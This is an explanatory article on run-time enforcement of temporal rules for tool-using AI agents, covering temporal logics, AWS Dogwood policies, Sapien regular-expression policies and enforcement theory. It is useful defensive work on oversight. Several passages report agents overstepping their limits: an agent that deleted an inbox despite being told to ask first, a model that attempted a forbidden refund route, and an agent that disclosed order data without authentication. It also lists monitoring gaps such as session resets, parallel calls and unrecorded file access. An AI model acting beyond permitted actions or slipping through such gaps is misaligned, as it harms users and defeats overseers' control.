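# Enforcing temporal-logic rules on AI agents without losing task performance

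## What is a temporal rule for an AI agent, and why enforce it at run time?

A temporal rule allows or forbids an action depending on earlier or later actions, or on the time. For example, "Never issue a refund before a manager approves it" is a temporal rule, because whether a refund breaks it depends on what happened earlier. "Never delete a customer record" is not, because any such deletion breaks it. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MENTOR* that company manuals for work such as booking travel or buying hardware contain many temporal rules. Companies now give such work to AI agents. Enforcing a rule at run time means checking each action while the agent works, before the action takes effect.

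### The agent loop

A large language model produces text, so a developer who wants it to act gives it a list of tools, such as functions that look up an order, issue a refund or send an e-mail. The model can then write a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives values for its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. The developer's code carries out the request, or Anthropic's servers do for some tools.

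OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and the list of tools. The model returns a tool call, and the application executes it and sends back the output. The model then returns either a final answer or more tool calls, which the application handles the same way.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as five formal transitions: infer, invoke, execute, feedback and terminate. Enforcement is possible because, between "invoke" and "execute", the call exists as data that an ordinary program can read but has not yet taken effect. An enforcer is a program that checks each proposed call at this point and can block, delay or replace it.

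To judge a temporal rule, the enforcer needs a trace, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls and their results. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, store each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. Kamath and colleagues also store facts read from the tools' data just before the call, such as who owns an order. Rules about hours and days also need timestamps. The enforcer compares the trace with a specification, the set of rules written in a formal language that a program can check.

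An agent's final answer may not show whether it followed the required procedure. Elkoussy and Perez give an example in which an agent answers the same question about a piece of software in two separate runs. In the first run, the agent searches the code, opens the file and answers from what it found. In the second, it answers from the model's memory. Both answers are correct and identical, so only the trace shows that the second run skipped the procedure.

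### A trace in which every call looks harmless

A customer-service agent for an online shop might have three temporal rules. An ordering rule requires it to authenticate a customer before it reads an order. A cooldown limits it to one reminder per customer in any 24 hours. A quiet-hours rule forbids it from sending messages from 21:00 to 08:00. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated service conversations in retail and air travel, has a similar ordering rule in its retail policy, which requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before any other task.

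Here is a trace of this agent at work on an unpaid order.

| Step | Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 16:40 | authenticate (customer 17) | confirmed |
| 2 | Monday 16:41 | read order 501 | belongs to customer 17, unpaid |
| 3 | Monday 16:42 | send reminder (customer 17) | sent |
| 4 | Tuesday 09:15 | read order 501 | still unpaid |
| 5 | Tuesday 09:16 | send reminder (customer 17) | sent |

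Step 5 is acceptable on its own. The customer owes money, the hour is reasonable, and the call is the same as the one in step 3. But it comes 16 hours and 34 minutes after the first reminder, which breaks the cooldown. Without step 3, step 5 would be allowed. A filter that checks each call with no record of earlier ones cannot tell these two cases apart.

An agent can also break a temporal rule by skipping a required step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. One tool estimates how the camera moved, and a second tool uses that estimate to mark moving objects. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before anything uses it. In the recorded run, the agent validated only the final output, which passed its format check even though it relied on an unchecked estimate.

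### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about sequences of steps. Its basic propositions are true or false at each step. For the shop agent, *auth* is true at a step where the agent authenticates the customer, *read* where it reads an order, and *remind* where it sends a reminder. Temporal operators relate what is true at different steps.

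Computer scientists first used LTL to specify concurrent programs, where it describes infinite runs. An agent's run ends, so it calls for the finite-sequence version that De Giacomo and Vardi define in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The first four rows below follow their definitions. The fifth operator refers to earlier steps in the trace instead of later ones.

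| Operator | Reading | True at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | step *i* is not the last, and φ holds at step *i* + 1 |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ holds at step *i* or at some later step |
| □φ | always | φ holds at step *i* and at every later step to the end |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some step *j*, at *i* or later, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to but excluding *j* |
| O φ | once in the past | φ holds at step *i* or at some earlier step |

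A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. With these operators the ordering rule becomes

□(*read* → O *auth*)

or in words: always, if the agent reads an order, then at that point or earlier it has authenticated the customer. The trace above satisfies the formula, because the reads come at steps 2 and 4 and the authentication at step 1. Swap the first two steps and the formula fails, though the agent has made exactly the same five calls. Li and colleagues write their ordering rules in this form too.

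The same rule has a forward-looking form, ¬*read* U *auth*, which requires that the agent read no order until it authenticates. This is slightly too strong, because "until" also requires the agent to authenticate at some point. An agent that only tells a caller the shop's opening hours would break it. Anand and colleagues therefore use a "weak until", written W, for their rule that a travel agent must check the distance before it books. Booking is forbidden until the check happens, and for the whole run if it never does. The formulas ¬*read* W *auth* and □(*read* → O *auth*) accept the same traces.

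The backward-looking version is convenient for an enforcer because everything it mentions is already in the trace when the agent proposes the call. It can also take less computation. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* reviews logics that use only past operators and reports an exponential saving in computing the finite-state machine that corresponds to a formula.

Rules can give unexpected results at the end of a trace. Suppose the shop wants at most one reminder per run, and someone writes □(*remind* → ○□¬*remind*), meaning that after a reminder, from the next step on, there are no more reminders. If the agent sends its only reminder as the very last call, there is no next step, so ○ is false by definition and the run violates the formula even though the agent sent only one reminder. The correct version is □(*remind* → ¬○◇*remind*), which requires that no further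 reminder follow. De Giacomo and Vardi also point out that □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring on an infinite run, but only that φ holds at the last step on a finite one.

Plain LTL measures time in steps rather than hours, so the 24-hour cooldown and the quiet hours need operators with time bounds. It also needs a way to track data, because authentication as customer 17 should not unlock the orders of customer 22. The specification that Kamath and colleagues wrote for the τ-bench rule therefore requires that an earlier login succeeded, that the order exists, and that the authenticated user owns it. Anand and colleagues keep a separate record for each pair of cities, so that a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not allow a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

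Formalising a rule also means deciding things that the English sentence leaves open. Under the formula above, Monday's authentication still counts on Tuesday morning. The shop may have meant that, or it may have wanted a new login for every conversation.

### Safety properties and obligations

All three of the shop agent's rules are prohibitions, which computer scientists call safety properties. Other rules are obligations, which they call liveness properties. For example, the agent must alert the fraud team after a customer reports a stolen card. In LTL, this is □(*stolen* → ◇*alert*).

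*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the difference by treating a property as a set *P* of permitted executions. *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into an execution in *P*. The violation happens at an identifiable point, such as the second reminder at 09:16, and nothing afterwards can repair it. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into an execution in *P*. For example, however long the agent has delayed the alert to the fraud team, it could still send it next.

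Many rules mix the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Until" is one of their examples. The rule ¬*read* U *auth* is equivalent to the safety property ¬*read* W *auth* together with the liveness property ◇*auth*.

Their executions are infinite, whereas an agent's run ends, and its end settles every open obligation. Enforcers therefore treat prohibitions and obligations differently. The system of Li and colleagues blocks a pending call that would violate a prohibition, but waits until the run ends to judge an obligation that depends on a later step. Elkoussy and Perez likewise check "eventually" rules on the completed trace. Anand and colleagues act a little earlier. They model the end of the run as a call named *done*, which their enforcer refuses while an obligation, which they call an "open duty", remains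 unfulfilled. This prevents the agent from ending the run too soon, but does not make it do the outstanding work.

A system can satisfy every safety property by doing nothing, as the software newsletter Computer Things points out. An enforcer that refused every call would keep the shop's three rules but would be useless.

### Four ways to get compliance

The simplest method is to write the rules into the prompt. It needs no extra software and covers rules too vague to formalise, but compliance then depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline agent whose tools execute any well-formed request, including those that the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures left a wrong entry in the database and produced no error message. Stronger models make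 fewer mistakes, but Kamath and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, try to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account although its prompt allowed only the original payment method or a gift card. An instruction can also drop out of the prompt. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that an agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, after she had told it to ask first. Yue's explanation, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, is that the inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited context. Her instruction, an ordering rule stored only in that conversation, was lost in the process.

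Training can make the model itself more likely to follow the rules. Elkoussy and Perez scored compliance from 0 to 1, as the weighted share of rules that a trace satisfies, and made that score half of the reward in reinforcement learning on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On patterns held out from training, compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and answer accuracy by 38. That is a large gain from 300 training examples, but in these artificial tasks the prescribed procedure is also the way to compute the right answer, so compliance and accuracy would be expected to rise together. A better-trained model runs into fewer refusals and needs less correction. Training cannot guarantee compliance on the next run, however, because the model still draws its calls from a probability distribution and can still break a rule, even if it rarely does.

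A second model can act as a judge that reads the policy and the proposed action and decides whether to allow the action. Such a judge can interpret prose, so if a travel policy permits business class only for an "urgent reason", it can read the traveller's e-mail and assess whether the reason is urgent. But Reddy and colleagues call such a judge "another stochastic model call", and it can err in the same ways as the agent it supervises. Kamath and colleagues describe a τ-bench conversation in which a user named Sofia Li asks to return a camera. The agent looked up her order and disclosed the details without authenticating her, even though DynaGuard, a model trained to judge compliance with written policies, was monitoring the agent. A judge can reduce the number of violations, by an amount that depends on the judge, but it cannot guarantee that there will be none.

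A deterministic enforcer is an ordinary program that always returns the same verdict for the same trace and proposed call, and a customer cannot change that verdict by persuasion. Li and colleagues place it in the tradition of the reference monitor, a trusted component of a computer system that untrusted code cannot bypass. Checking a trace against a temporal specification also predates language models. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls it the defining task of runtime verification, an established branch of computer science, and observes that the defences shipped with today's agents are mostly rule-based. An enforcer guarantees only that no call that violates a safety rule in the specification will execute.

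That guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the enforcer, and Li and colleagues concede that their trace does not record what happens inside an opaque script. The trace must also be accurate, and an attacker who can write into the data it records could make it false. A deterministic program cannot by itself interpret a tool result written in free text, so Anand and colleagues add a language model that translates such results into formal facts, which brings back some uncertainty. Reddy and colleagues stress that their checks guarantee only that a violating action is blocked, and the task may still fail if the agent cannot recover. Anand and colleagues saw agents try blocked calls over and over and never finish.

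### Conformance, completion, utility and harm

Four measures describe how an agent performs under rules. Conformance is the share of runs in which the trace breaks no rule of the specification. Completion is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task, whether or not it breaks a rule. Utility is the share of runs in which it finishes the task and breaks no rule. Harm rate applies to adversarial runs, in which a user tries to get something forbidden. It is the share of those runs in which the agent breaks a rule and completes the harmful goal. Since a run counts as harmful only if the agent also breaks a rule, perfect conformance makes the harm rate zero by definition, even if the agent does damage that no rule covers.

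Kamath and colleagues report conformance, utility and harm, but not completion, and that omission matters for judging how enforcement affects task performance. Suppose that without an enforcer an agent finishes 80 tasks out of 100 and breaks a rule in 15 of those 80. Its completion is 80%, but its utility is 65%, because utility counts only tasks finished without breaking a rule. With an enforcer, it breaks no rules and finishes 70 tasks. Utility rises five points, to 70%, while completion falls ten. Completion always lies between utility and utility plus the share of runs that break a rule, so completion equals utility when conformance is 100%.

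Whether the ten lost points are a real loss depends on what the 15 runs that broke a rule were doing. If they gave refunds to fraudsters, the shop never wanted them finished. But if some of them did something that the written rule forbids and the shop's actual policy allows, stopping them is a false block that prevents useful work.

The central question is whether an enforcer can guarantee that an agent follows the rule without lowering its task completion rate. The shop agent shows that the answer depends heavily on the task. At 09:16 on Tuesday, the enforcer blocks the second reminder. If the job is to get the order paid this week, the agent can wait until 16:42 to send it. But if the job is to remind the customer again before noon, the agent cannot finish it without breaking the rule.

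## How are cooldowns, quiet hours and ordering rules written down?

Plain LTL cannot express a rule that delays Tuesday's second reminder until 16:42. Metric temporal logic adds time bounds to the operators, and first-order temporal logic adds variables for customers, orders or amounts. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) has both. Dogwood, a policy language that Amazon released in August 2026, builds on MFOTL.

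### Time bounds and variables

Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, give each step of a trace a timestamp and a set of events. An event has a name and arguments, so *remind*(17) is a reminder to customer 17. Timestamps are whole numbers that never decrease. The main operator for the past is "since":

φ S[a, b] ψ is true at step *i* when ψ is true at some step *j*, between *a* and *b* time units ago, and φ is true at every step after *j* up to and including *i*.

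The "once in the past" operator, O, can also take a time bound. O[a, b] ψ is true when ψ was true at some step between *a* and *b* time units ago. Without a bound, O covers every step back to the start of the trace, as in plain LTL.

With timestamps in minutes, and with ∀ for "for all", the shop's rules become:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ordering | □ ∀o ∀c (*read*(o) ∧ *owns*(c, o) → O *auth*(c)) |
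| Cooldown | □ ∀c (*remind*(c) → ¬O[1, 1439] *remind*(c)) |
| Quiet hours | □ ∀c (*message*(c) → 08:00 ≤ local time < 21:00) |

The ordering rule requires that whenever the agent reads order o, the customer c who owns it has authenticated at that point or earlier. The call contains only the order number, so the enforcer must look up the owner in the shop's data. If an order number has no owner on record, *owns*(c, o) is false for every customer and the formula permits the read. Kamath and colleagues' specification therefore also requires that the order exist.

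In the cooldown formula, the same c appears on both sides of the arrow, so only an earlier reminder to the same customer counts. The interval stops at 1,439 minutes because a reminder exactly 24 hours (1,440 minutes) after the last one is allowed. It starts at 1 because "once in the past" includes the present step, so starting at 0 would make every reminder count as its own predecessor and forbid them all. Starting at 1 allows two reminders in the same minute, so a real enforcer needs a finer clock or a count of reminders. Hublet and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for automatic doors, where no door may open between 2 and 5 time units after it last opened.

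### The rules applied call by call

The trace below shows a longer run of the shop agent with a second customer. Customer 17 owns order 501 and customer 22 owns order 733. Reminders count as messages. A blocked call never executes, so later checks do not count it as a read or a reminder.

| Time | Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:40 | authenticate (17) | allow | no rule restricts it |
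| Monday 16:41 | read order 501 | allow | its owner, 17, has authenticated |
| Monday 16:42 | remind (17) | allow | no earlier reminder to 17, and within hours |
| Monday 16:44 | read order 733 | block | its owner, 22, has not authenticated |
| Monday 16:46 | authenticate (22) | allow | no rule restricts it |
| Monday 16:47 | read order 733 | allow | 22 has now authenticated |
| Monday 16:48 | remind (22) | allow | the only earlier reminder went to 17 |
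| Monday 21:30 | message (22) | block | quiet hours |
| Tuesday 09:16 | remind (17) | block | 994 minutes since the last reminder to 17 |
| Tuesday 16:42 | remind (17) | allow | 1,440 minutes since the last reminder to 17 |

If the blocked attempt on Tuesday at 09:16 counted as a reminder, it would restart the cooldown, and the agent could not remind customer 17 until Wednesday morning.

Without the variable, the cooldown would be □(*remind* → ¬O[1, 1439] *remind*). The reminder to customer 22 at 16:48 would then break the rule, because the agent reminded customer 17 six minutes earlier. A shop with 10,000 unpaid orders could send only one reminder a day. Dropping the variable from the ordering rule would instead make it looser, and the read of order 733 at 16:44 would pass.

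Hublet and colleagues point out that propositional temporal logic treats each action as a single unit, so it cannot relate data values from an unlimited range. A developer could define a separate proposition for each customer instead of using variables, but would then need the full list of customers in advance.

### Conditions on the clock

An enforcer can apply the quiet-hours rule without any history, as long as it knows the current time. MFOTL's time bounds measure the time between two steps, not the time of day, so the enforcer has to receive the clock reading as data.

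Amazon Web Services (AWS) separates the two kinds of condition in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Temporal policies* uses "temporal" only for conditions on what happened earlier in a session. Cedar, the older AWS policy language that Dogwood extends, handles conditions on the clock. In Cedar, the shop's rule tests whether `context.system.now.toTime()` is at least `duration("8h")` and less than `duration("21h")`.

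AWS's policy engine uses UTC, and *時間型政策支援*, the Chinese edition of AWS's page on time-based policies, warns that the engine does not convert time zones. For a shop in New York, 08:00 to 21:00 is 13:00 to 02:00 UTC in winter. This period runs past midnight UTC, so the rule has to test for "from 13:00 *or* before 02:00". In summer both limits move an hour earlier, so someone has to edit the rule twice a year. A shop with customers in several time zones would need separate limits for each zone.

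### Dogwood

A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request based on who makes it (the principal), what it does (the action), what it acts on (the resource) and details such as its arguments. AgentCore refuses every request unless some `permit` applies, and a single applicable `forbid` overrides all permits. Dogwood adds a second kind of condition, `when temporal`, for rules that depend on earlier requests, which Cedar cannot refer to. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the event history and passes the result to Cedar, which then decides as usual. In AgentCore this happens at a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's code.

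AgentCore stores up to three kinds of event for each call. A `request` event holds the arguments. A `response` event appears only when the tool returns successfully, and holds the arguments and the output. An `error` event appears when a policy denies the call or the tool fails.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a cooldown that blocks a second transfer of funds within a minute of the last one, whoever the recipient is. Adapted to the shop, with a longer window and a line for the customer, it looks like this:

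```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___send_reminder",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Shop___send_reminder"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.customerId: context.input.customerId
    }
};
```

`forbid` makes this rule a prohibition, and `principal` with no condition applies it to every caller. The `action` line limits it to the reminder tool, and the `resource` line names the gateway. `when temporal` begins the condition on history. `formerly within 24h` is the operator O with a time bound, and it checks for a successful reminder in the last 24 hours. `eventResource: resource` restricts the check to the same gateway, and AWS requires this line in every such condition. The last condition corresponds to the variable c in the formula and requires the earlier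 reminder and the current request to be for the same customer. AgentCore denies requests by default, so the shop also needs a `permit` for reminders, which can include the quiet-hours test.

The rule has to match `response` events because AgentCore includes the current request in the history it searches. A rule that matched `request` events would always match the current one and forbid every reminder, just as a lower bound of 0 would in the formula. But if the agent sends two reminders to customer 17 in parallel, neither has a response yet when the gateway checks the other, so both go out. In InfoQ's example of the same problem, three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all pass a $5,000 cap that adds up responses, while a cap that adds up requests stops the third. The shop could prevent this by counting reminder requests to the customer over 24 hours, including the current one, and forbidding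 the call when the count exceeds one. That version would also count reminders that the tool failed to deliver.

The ordering rule uses `formerly within` the other way round, in a `permit` that allows reading an order only if an earlier authentication succeeded. Dogwood can require that a field of the earlier event equal a field of the current request, so the simplest design gives the order tool a customer number as a second argument and has the tool reject an order that belongs to someone else. Adding an unconditional `permit` for the same tool would defeat the rule, because either permit is enough on its own. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a walkthrough for a banking agent, puts several conditions that should all hold before a trade into separate permits, so meeting any one of them is enough to permit the trade.

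`since within` corresponds to the operator S. It is typically used for an approval that covers only one action. Suppose the shop permits a refund only if no refund has succeeded since the manager's last approval, and that approval is less than an hour old. The first refund after the approval passes. Once its response enters the history, the condition stays false until the manager approves again. With `formerly within`, one approval would allow any number of refunds for an hour.

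`count` gives the number of matching events in a window, and `sum` adds up one of their fields. Both include the current request. AWS's rate limit forbids a transfer when the count over five minutes exceeds three, so the fourth transfer fails. Its budget rule has a threshold of 3,000, so two transfers of 1,000 pass and a third fails because it would bring the total to 3,000. `count` does not distinguish between the people who caused the events, so a rule that requires two approvals accepts two from the same manager. The open-source release adds an operator that counts distinct values, `count_distinct_within`.

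AWS's automated reasoning tools can prove properties of a set of Cedar policies, but they do not work on temporal conditions, which depend on past events. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS built a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Checking these conditions can also take longer as the event log grows.

AWS has extended the system twice since August. In October it released an open-source sandbox for agents on a developer's own computer, described in Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026). The sandbox records shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic in one event history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data by any of these routes. If the developer gives the agent direct access to files, its use of those files is neither checked against the rules nor recorded. In one demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten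 minutes. If it tries a fourth post, the refusal names the rule, so the agent can tell that it has to wait.

The service added in December drafts policies from a company's procedures and tool-call logs, flags conflicting rules, and shows which recorded calls a policy change would have blocked. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), the service deploys approved policies to the AgentCore gateway or to the sandbox.

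### What a session remembers

AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the application that calls the gateway chooses the session ID. AWS documents these limits:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Longest time window in a condition | 24 hours |
| Temporal policies per policy engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Effect of adding or updating a temporal policy | active sessions end |

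A 24-hour cooldown just fits within the longest window, but it works only if Monday's and Tuesday's calls belong to the same session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new ID for each conversation. If the shop does this and Tuesday's conversation is new, the history is empty at 09:16 and the second reminder goes out. A daily cooldown needs an ID that stays the same from day to day, which the page suggests for daily limits. The shop could, for example, make one from the customer number.

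Even a stable ID may not be enough, because AgentCore also ties each session to the caller's authenticated identity. If a nightly job and a support worker's agent both remind customer 17, their reminders are recorded in separate histories, and each can send one a day. All reminders must therefore be sent under one identity. Sessions expire after 24 hours without activity, but this doesn't affect the daily limit because a reminder that old no longer counts.

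When the shop edits any temporal policy, the next request in each open session fails with an error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. The ordering rule then blocks the agent until the customer logs in again, because it requires an earlier authentication. The cooldown blocks a call only if the history contains an earlier event that forbids it, so the agent can send a second reminder to everyone it reminded that morning.

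AWS's August walkthrough and its documentation differ on what happens when a request arrives with no session ID. In the walkthrough, the gateway generates an ID, which would mean an empty history and no cooldown. In the documentation, the gateway does not generate one, and the request fails if the engine has a temporal policy. AWS also warns that a rate limit does not protect against a caller who controls the session ID, since the caller can reset the count by starting a new session. An agent running inside AgentCore cannot do this, because the platform carries its session ID in a signed token.

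A seven-day cooldown can't be written directly as a Dogwood rule, because no condition can look back further than 24 hours and AWS deletes older events. The shop would have to keep reminder dates in its own database and give the agent a tool that checks whether a customer is due for one. A Dogwood rule could then permit a reminder only if this tool returned "yes" for the same customer within the last minute, and `since within` could limit each "yes" to a single reminder. This turns the cooldown into an ordering rule whose reliability depends on the database.

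The 24-hour limit also changes the ordering rule from "has authenticated at some time in the past" to "has authenticated within the last 24 hours". Many shops would prefer this stricter rule, under which customer 17's login in the trace above would expire on Tuesday at 16:40.

"One reminder per calendar day" is a different rule from a 24-hour cooldown because it allows a reminder on Monday afternoon and another on Tuesday morning. Dogwood's windows run back from the present moment, so they cannot start at midnight. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add clock-based windows and obligations, which the August release lacks.

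The limits of 25 policies and three operators matter more for long procedures than for the shop's three rules. AWS uses one policy for each link in a chain of required steps and two policies, one in each direction, for a pair of mutually exclusive actions, so a long company manual could use up all 25.

### Sapien's regular expressions

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that uses regular expressions, a notation for patterns in sequences, instead of temporal logic. For each task, a language model writes a new policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls from start to finish. The engine allows a call only if the calls so far, together with the new one, could begin a permitted sequence.

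A dot means "then", a plus sign between two patterns means "either", a star means "any number of times", and a plus sign after a pattern means "one or more times". For the task of checking a customer's orders and reminding customer 17, a policy might be:

```
authenticate@login . (read_order(order_id=PREDICATE(is_theirs)))+ . send_reminder(customer_id=17)
```

Here `@login` saves the arguments and result of the authentication under the name "login". `is_theirs` is a short Python function that checks the proposed order number against the saved result, assuming the authentication tool returns a list of the customer's orders. The engine blocks the agent from reading an order first because no permitted sequence starts that way. It also blocks a second reminder because the expression contains only one.

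Another operator, ||, lets two sub-tasks interleave in any order while each keeps its own internal order. This can make it ambiguous which sub-task a call belongs to. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, an agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and reply to a question from Bob, and each sub-task begins with an e-mail search. The agent searches for "Bob" and then for "Acme", and the engine keeps both possible ways of matching the searches to the sub-tasks. When the agent proposes to forward message 9, the check that this is the Acme invoice succeeds under only one matching, so the engine drops the other. It then checks the reply against the search for "Bob".

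The ordering rule fits this style naturally, but the cooldown and the quiet hours don't, because a Sapien policy controls which calls the agent makes, not when. The notation has no operator for time, although a Python function inside a policy could read the system clock, which would be enough for quiet hours. Each policy also covers a single task, so the history of Tuesday's task doesn't include a reminder the agent sent during Monday's.

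Dogwood is the best choice for cooldowns of up to 24 hours, and it handles quiet hours with an ordinary Cedar condition. It can also express the ordering rule, but a procedure with many steps is easier to read as one Sapien expression than as a series of separate permits. But that expression has to include every legitimate route through the task. Sapien's policies sometimes blocked the agent because they omitted a tool it needed to read something. Even so, in most tests the agent finished nearly as many tasks as one with no policy. A cooldown in temporal logic restricts only the reminders, so its author does not have to foresee what else the agent will do.

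## Which temporal rules can be enforced at all?

Some rules cannot be guaranteed by any program, even if a developer writes them precisely. Dogwood's gateway can refuse a second reminder, but it cannot make an agent alert the fraud team. An enforcer may be able to end the run, drop a call, delay a call or make a call of its own, and the rules it can guarantee depend on which of these it can do.

### Stopping the run

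Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies enforcers that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating system security checks mostly work this way. The paper proves that such enforcers can enforce only safety properties.

The proof assumes that the enforcer observes only one execution, so the policy must judge each execution on its own. A rule that an agent's discounts must not depend on the customer's nationality cannot be enforced this way, because one execution does not show what the agent would have offered someone else. The enforcer also cannot predict later steps, and the program might halt at any moment. If the execution so far breaks the policy, the enforcer must therefore stop it, even if a later step could repair the violation. Finally, the enforcer must reject a bad execution after finitely many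 steps, so every violation must appear in some finite beginning of the execution. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

The duty to alert the fraud team does not meet these conditions. A trace that ends with the report of a stolen card breaks the rule, but the same trace followed by an alert satisfies it. An enforcer that stopped the agent at the report would prevent the alert. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who must provide a service once the customer has paid. The enforcer can forbid the seller to do anything else after the payment, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

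Schneider describes these enforcers as state machines, which he calls security automata. For the shop's ordering rule and a single customer, the machine has two states, "not authenticated" and "authenticated". A successful login moves it from the first to the second. Only the second state has a transition for reading an order, so the enforcer intervenes if the agent tries to read one before a successful login.

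Enforcers for AI agents usually refuse a forbidden call and let the agent try something else, rather than ending the run. Schneider considered this variant too, and concluded that notifying the program instead of terminating it does not enlarge the set of policies an enforcer can enforce.

### Soundness and transparency

A useful definition of enforcement has to rule out an enforcer that simply refuses every call. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), treat an enforcer as a machine that turns one sequence of actions into another. For an agent, the input σ is the sequence of calls that the model proposes, and the output τ is the sequence that actually executes. With *P*(σ) for "σ obeys the rule", they require two things for every input σ:

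| Requirement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Soundness | *P*(τ) |
| Transparency | if *P*(σ), then τ is equivalent to σ |

The designer chooses what counts as equivalent, and the strictest choice requires τ and σ to be identical. An enforcer that refuses every call is sound but not transparent, and the reverse is true of one that only logs calls.

Transparency is the formal counterpart of preserving task performance. If the agent would have finished a task without breaking a rule, a transparent enforcer lets the same calls execute, and the agent still finishes. A sound and transparent enforcer therefore cannot lower utility, provided that its presence does not change what the model proposes. It can lower completion, because transparency covers only runs that obey the rule. It can also produce false blocks, because transparency is defined relative to the rule as written.

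If the agent proposes a violation during a run, the definition requires only that the enforcer's output obey the rule. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent proposes the forbidden second reminder to customer 17 at 09:16, then proposes sending customer 22 a tracking number at 09:20. Three enforcers could respond as follows.

| Response to the violation | Reminder to customer 17 | Tracking number to customer 22 |
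|---|---|---|
| End the run | never goes out | never goes out |
| Drop the reminder | never goes out | goes out at 09:20 |
| Delay the reminder | goes out at 16:42 | goes out at 09:20 |

All three are sound and transparent, although the first leaves both customers without their messages. With a safety rule, the enforcer keeps this freedom until the end of the run, because once the agent has proposed a violation, every continuation of the input breaks the rule and transparency no longer restricts the enforcer.

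Hublet and colleagues use a tighter definition. They check each new action against the corrected trace, from which the enforcer has already removed any violations, and the enforcer must leave the action alone if it complies. Ending the run fails this test because the message to customer 22 breaks no rule. But the definition still allows the enforcer to drop the reminder, and if customer 17 needed it, the order stays unpaid.

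### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti and colleagues call an enforcer that can suppress actions and insert new ones an edit automaton. It can enforce some obligations by holding actions back until the trace is compliant. Suppose the shop's agent must send a receipt after every refund. When the agent proposes a refund, the edit automaton reports success but withholds the call. When the agent proposes the receipt, the automaton executes both. If the agent never proposes the receipt, the refund never happens and the trace stays compliant. Database transactions similarly make a group of changes visible only when the group is complete.

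Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every computable "infinite renewal" property that an empty run satisfies. An infinite run complies with such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties. It excludes the rule that an agent must eventually close every support ticket it opens, because the agent might always open a new ticket before closing the previous one. Every ticket would eventually close, but some ticket would always be open, so the automaton could never release the actions it had held back.

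This difficulty disappears when every run ends. Edit automata can then enforce any rule that an empty run satisfies, as long as a program can decide whether a finished run satisfies it. An agent's runs end, so in theory an enforcer could guarantee almost any obligation.

The theory assumes, however, that the enforcer can convincingly pretend that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot do this with an e-mail if the program needs the reply. Tool-calling agents constantly run into this problem, because the model reads the result of one call before it proposes the next. If the receipt must quote a reference number from the refund tool, an enforcer that holds back the refund would have to invent the number. Delay can also change what an action does. For example, a flight booking held back for ten minutes may fail because someone else has taken the seat. The enforcer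 may also lack the credentials to insert a call itself. It can therefore hold back a call safely only if it can predict the result and the call will still work later. For many tools, that leaves it with little more power than Schneider's enforcer.

### When a rule is still undecided

An enforcer has to judge a trace before it is complete. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts for this in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. A rule is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, *violated* if none does, and *undecided* otherwise, so only an undecided verdict can change later.

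The formula ¬*read* U *auth* is the form of the ordering rule that also requires an authentication. If the agent begins by looking up the shop's opening hours, the rule is still undecided. It becomes permanently satisfied if the agent then authenticates the customer, or permanently violated if the agent reads an order before authenticating.

The cooldown is never "satisfied" while the agent is running, because another reminder could still break it, so its verdict stays undecided unless a violation occurs. An enforcer for a prohibition therefore lets the agent continue while the verdict is undecided and blocks any call that would change it to "violated".

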